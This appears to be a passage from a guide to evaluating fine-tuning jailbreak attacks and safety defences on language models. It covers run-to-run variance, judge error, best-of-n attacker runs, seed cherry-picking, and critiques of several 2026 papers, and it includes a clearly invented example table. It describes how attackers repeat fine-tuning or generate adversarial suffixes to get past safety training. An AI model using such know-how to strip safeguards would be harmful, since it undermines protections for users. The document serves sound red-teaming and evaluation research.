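| What changed between runs | New answers from one fine-tuned model usually vary less than new rounds of fine-tuning |
| The mean and the standard deviation | They give the typical result and how far single runs fall from it |
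| The attacker's best run, and out of how many | An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the most compliant model |
| A confidence interval for the difference between the defences | It shows which sizes of benefit fit the data |
| The judge's version, instructions, cut-off and error rates for each defence | More runs do not correct a biased judge |
| Usefulness before and after the attack, and after ordinary fine-tuning | A broken model can have a low ASR |
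| How the researchers chose the settings, and on which requests | Settings tuned on the test requests make a defence look better than it is |

A report should also state how long the attack trained the model, ideally with results for more than one length. Zloczower and colleagues cite a check from earlier research on adversarial attacks: double the number of attack steps and see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the original test was too weak. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker decides how long to train, so a defence that holds only for a short attack offers little protection.

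### An invented example

This example uses invented results. Researchers compare two defences on the same safety-tuned model by running the identity-shifting attack six times against each. They shuffle the training examples with a new seed for every run but always use the same 100 test requests. They chose both defences' settings beforehand, using other requests and seeds. To check the judge, they labelled 100 answers by hand for each defence.

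| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR in each run | 12%, 18%, 15%, 22%, 58%, 25% | 41%, 46%, 38%, 52%, 44%, 49% |
| Mean ASR | 25% | 45% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 16.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Attacker's best of six runs | 58% | 52% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counted as successes | 2 of 74 | 2 of 54 |
| Successful attacks that the judge missed | 2 of 26 | 3 of 46 |
| School mathematics score before and after the attack | 36% and 34% | 36% and 35% |
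| Harmless requests refused before the attack | 7% | 6% |

The mean is 20 points lower with Defence A, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points. The results permit this conclusion:

> Over six fine-tuning runs per defence on one safety-tuned model, the attack succeeded 20 percentage points less often on average with Defence A than with Defence B (95% confidence interval 2 to 38). The two defended models were about equally useful. The attacker's best run succeeded on 58% of requests with Defence A and 52% with Defence B, so the results do not show that Defence A is safer against an attacker who can repeat the attack.

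The judge's errors barely affect this conclusion, since correcting for them would change the means to about 25% and 46%. The 58% run affects it much more. If the researchers had dismissed that run as a failed experiment, Defence A would have had a mean of 18%, a standard deviation of 5 points and a best attack of 25%. It would have looked safer than Defence B even against an attacker who repeats the attack.

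The example also shows why the difference needs its own interval. The 95% intervals for the two means, calculated separately, are 7% to 43% and 40% to 50%. These overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero, so a reader who saw only the separate intervals might wrongly conclude that the results show no difference.

### Standard deviation, standard error and range

Papers often print a result as a mean followed by "±" and a second number, without explaining the second number. For Defence A, it could be the standard deviation, 16.8 points, or the standard error, which is

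16.8 / √6 ≈ 6.9 points

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from the mean, while the standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. A reader who mistook the standard error in "25 ± 6.9" for the standard deviation would think a result of 58% almost impossible, although one of the six runs produced it. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, recommends the standard deviation for showing how much a newly trained model is likely to differ from the average.

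Some papers instead show a band from the lowest run to the highest, which is 12% to 58% for Defence A. Adding runs also affects the three measures differently. The table shows their average values, in percentage points, if results follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation of 10.

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | Distance from lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 16.9 |
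| 6 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 25.3 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 37.3 |

A study with 20 runs therefore tends to have a wider band than a study with three, even though it estimates the mean more precisely. Comparing one paper's band with another's standard error would make the study with more runs look less reliable.

### Two papers from 2026

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) are unusually open in *DACE* about which results they repeated. Their defence trains two models against each other, one that disguises harmful requests and one that learns to refuse them. They tested it against prompt-based attacks rather than fine-tuning attacks, but the reporting problems are much the same.

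Every row in the paper's main tables comes from one training run, according to its appendix. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper also reports the result of each of three full training runs with different seeds. On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the success rates were 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6% with DACE, and 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% with MAGIC, an earlier defence of the same type. The means differ by 12.8 points and the larger standard deviation is about 1.6, so differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain the gap.

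Yu and colleagues also identify differences that they consider noise. The two defended models complied with 94.1% and 94.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they describe this ability as preserved, not improved.

By the same standard, some of their single-run results are doubtful. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 7.5% with DACE and 7.6% with MAGIC. They count this among the 23 of 27 safety results on which DACE beats MAGIC, but the difference is far smaller than the variation between seeds on the 7B model. They also credit three parts of their method with improvements of 2.0, 2.8 and 8.2 points, based on one run per version. Given the spreads they measured, two single runs would have to differ by about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only the 8.2-point improvement is that large.

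An average can also hide variation between reruns meant to show that a result is consistent. Yu and colleagues report that their own reruns of MAGIC came within 0.15 points of its published result of 19.8% on the disguised requests, but this figure uses the average of two reruns. One was 1.4 points above the published result and the other was 1.7 points below.

The choice of judge matters more here than the choice of seed. Yu and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train DACE and to score it in the main table. When they rescored the same models with two other judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, the attack success rate against DACE on the disguised requests rose from 6.8% to 25.7% with both. The rate against MAGIC was 46.7% with WildGuard and 26.2% with GPT-4o. DACE's advantage was therefore 21 points with WildGuard but only half a point, or about ten answers in 2,000, with GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues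 acknowledge that their near-zero rates do not hold up under independent judges, but emphasise that the ranking does. On this test, however, the GPT-4o scores provide almost no evidence for a ranking.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAGIC's figures are almost identical in the Qwen3Guard and WildGuard tables, although the two judges' results differed widely on the Qwen model. If WildGuard produced both sets of figures, the main table compares MAGIC under one judge with DACE under another.

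*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) compares attacks instead of defences. Its method trains a small model to generate suffixes, strings of odd text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. On Llama-2-13b-chat, the method succeeded on an average of 98.6% of requests across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. AmpleGCG-Plus, the attack it was compared with, was run only once and succeeded on 99%. These results don't favour either method on success rate, and a single run can't show how much AmpleGCG-Plus's results vary.

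Only the sampling of suffixes changed between the five runs. Rajput and Subramanyam explain that they kept the trained generator fixed, so the 1.1 points do not include the effect of retraining it. The equivalent for identity shifting would be to fine-tune a model once and collect its answers five times. That would leave out the variation from repeating the fine-tuning, which is probably most of the total.

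The paper's main table gives 96% for a separate run of the same test. The paper describes this as the lower end of the five-seed results, but it must be below all five. Each result is a whole number of successes out of 100, and no five such numbers that include 96 can have a mean of 98.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The lower result may be due to chance, though a reader could reasonably ask whether anything else changed between the runs.

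### What conferences and benchmarks ask for

NeurIPS (2022), a large machine learning conference, let authors answer "no" to a checklist question if they justified the answer, for example by saying that error bars would take too much computation. That excuse is weak for identity shifting, because each attack uses so few training examples.

The guidance has since become more specific. Under a 2024 version quoted in *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), authors should state what varied, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Papers for the 2026 conference still include a checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit (NeurIPS, 2026). A rule about describing error bars makes results easier to interpret, but it does not set a minimum number of runs.

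Beyer and colleagues want conferences to adopt mandatory guidelines for each subfield, and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. They warn that researchers are less likely to take general rules seriously if the rules are unrealistic or irrelevant to their work. Requiring several complete runs could be reasonable for fine-tuning attacks but would be impractical for training a large model from scratch.

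Benchmarks can standardise an attack without measuring how much its results vary. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain and colleagues mostly report the best result from 40 attack settings, which estimates what a persistent attacker could achieve, not the average or spread across repeated runs of the same attack. They did not try 40 settings for one attack, which alters a model's internal representation of the prompt, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute. The smaller search may partly explain why that attack looked comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

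### Selecting which runs to publish or repeat

Publishing only a defence's best seed can make a useless defence look effective. Suppose a researcher runs a defence that has no effect with five seeds, then compares the lowest attack success rate with that of one undefended run. If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the defence will appear to lower the success rate by about 12 points on average. With LoX's standard deviation of 32.7, the apparent benefit would be about 38 points.

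Researchers can choose the highest success rate when they want to measure the attacker's best run. Part of the chosen model's score may still come from lucky answers or errors by the judge, so they should score the model again on new requests.

Fixing the seed in advance avoids deliberate selection and makes an experiment easier to reproduce, but the result can still be unrepresentative. Gu and colleagues used seed 42 throughout their main experiments on altering models' activations and tried two more seeds in an appendix. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of their two measures of attack success was 42% with the original seed and 56% and 65% with the others. On the base version of the model, the original seed gave the highest result, 66%, compared with 60% and 55%.

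Tuning a defence on the test requests causes a similar problem, because the chosen settings may happen to suit those requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend that new test sets include a small, separate part for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They warn that people may come to accept results from the small part as sufficient. For identity shifting, the final test also needs new seeds, because settings that were lucky in training keep that advantage even when the test requests are separate.

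Researchers must also decide which experiments to repeat. Perin and colleagues repeated only the attack known to be noisy, which is a sensible use of limited resources but does not show that the other attacks are stable. Rajput and Subramanyam repeated their attack on a model where it nearly always succeeded, which left little room for variation. Their more striking result, 45% on GPT-4o compared with 22% for the rival, comes from one run of each. They explain that each extra seed on a commercial model would require 10,000 paid answers.

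Repeating a run only when its result is disappointing introduces a bias. Suppose a researcher accepts the first run if it is better than the defence's true average, but otherwise makes two more runs and reports the mean of all three. Only the unlucky results then move back towards the average. With a standard deviation of 32.7 points, this would make a defence look almost 9 points better on average. Deciding the number of runs beforehand prevents this bias.

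### Reading a paper with only one run

Readers should first check whether the paper has only one run per defence, because repeated runs may be in an appendix, as with LoX and DACE. A paper may also describe several "runs" or "rounds" that are only new answers from one fine-tuned model.

A single run is stronger evidence that a defence fails than that it works. If an attack succeeds on 77% of requests and the judge is accurate, an attacker can achieve 77% under those conditions. But if the attack succeeds on only 12%, the next run may still reach 77%.

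A simple calculation shows how little one good run rules out. Suppose a reader decides in advance that any run with a success rate above 50% is bad, and none of *n* independent runs is bad. With 95% confidence, the share of all possible runs that are bad is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of them bad | Share of all runs that could still be bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
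| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

A 40-point gap between single runs of two defences is good evidence of a difference if both give stable results, but it could easily be chance if either one's results vary as much as LoX's. Without an estimate of that variation, the ranking is unsettled.

| Result from one run per defence | What a reader can conclude | What to ask the authors |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR with a defence | The defence can fail in these conditions | Can they share answers that the judge counted as successes? |
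| Low ASR with a defence | The attack had little success in that run | What happens with other seeds and longer training? |
| Small gap between two defences | Neither defence is clearly better | What are the results of at least five new runs of each? |
| Large gap between two defences | One may be better, if results vary little | How much does each defence vary between runs? |
| ASR near 0% | The judge found almost no successes | Can the attacked model still answer ordinary requests? |

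The most useful question about any of these results is how many complete runs the authors made, including unpublished ones. Readers should also ask who chose the seed and when, whether the software shuffled the training examples, and whether the authors tuned the defence on the test requests. The answers can reveal selection or a fixed training order, but they cannot show how much the results vary between runs if that variation was not reported.

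If the authors have released the model and code, a reader can measure that variation directly. The reader can first reproduce the published result with the original seed to confirm that the set-up matches, then change only the seed and repeat the attack on each defence a fixed number of times. If the published result is far better than most of the new ones, the new average is a better estimate of how the defence usually performs.
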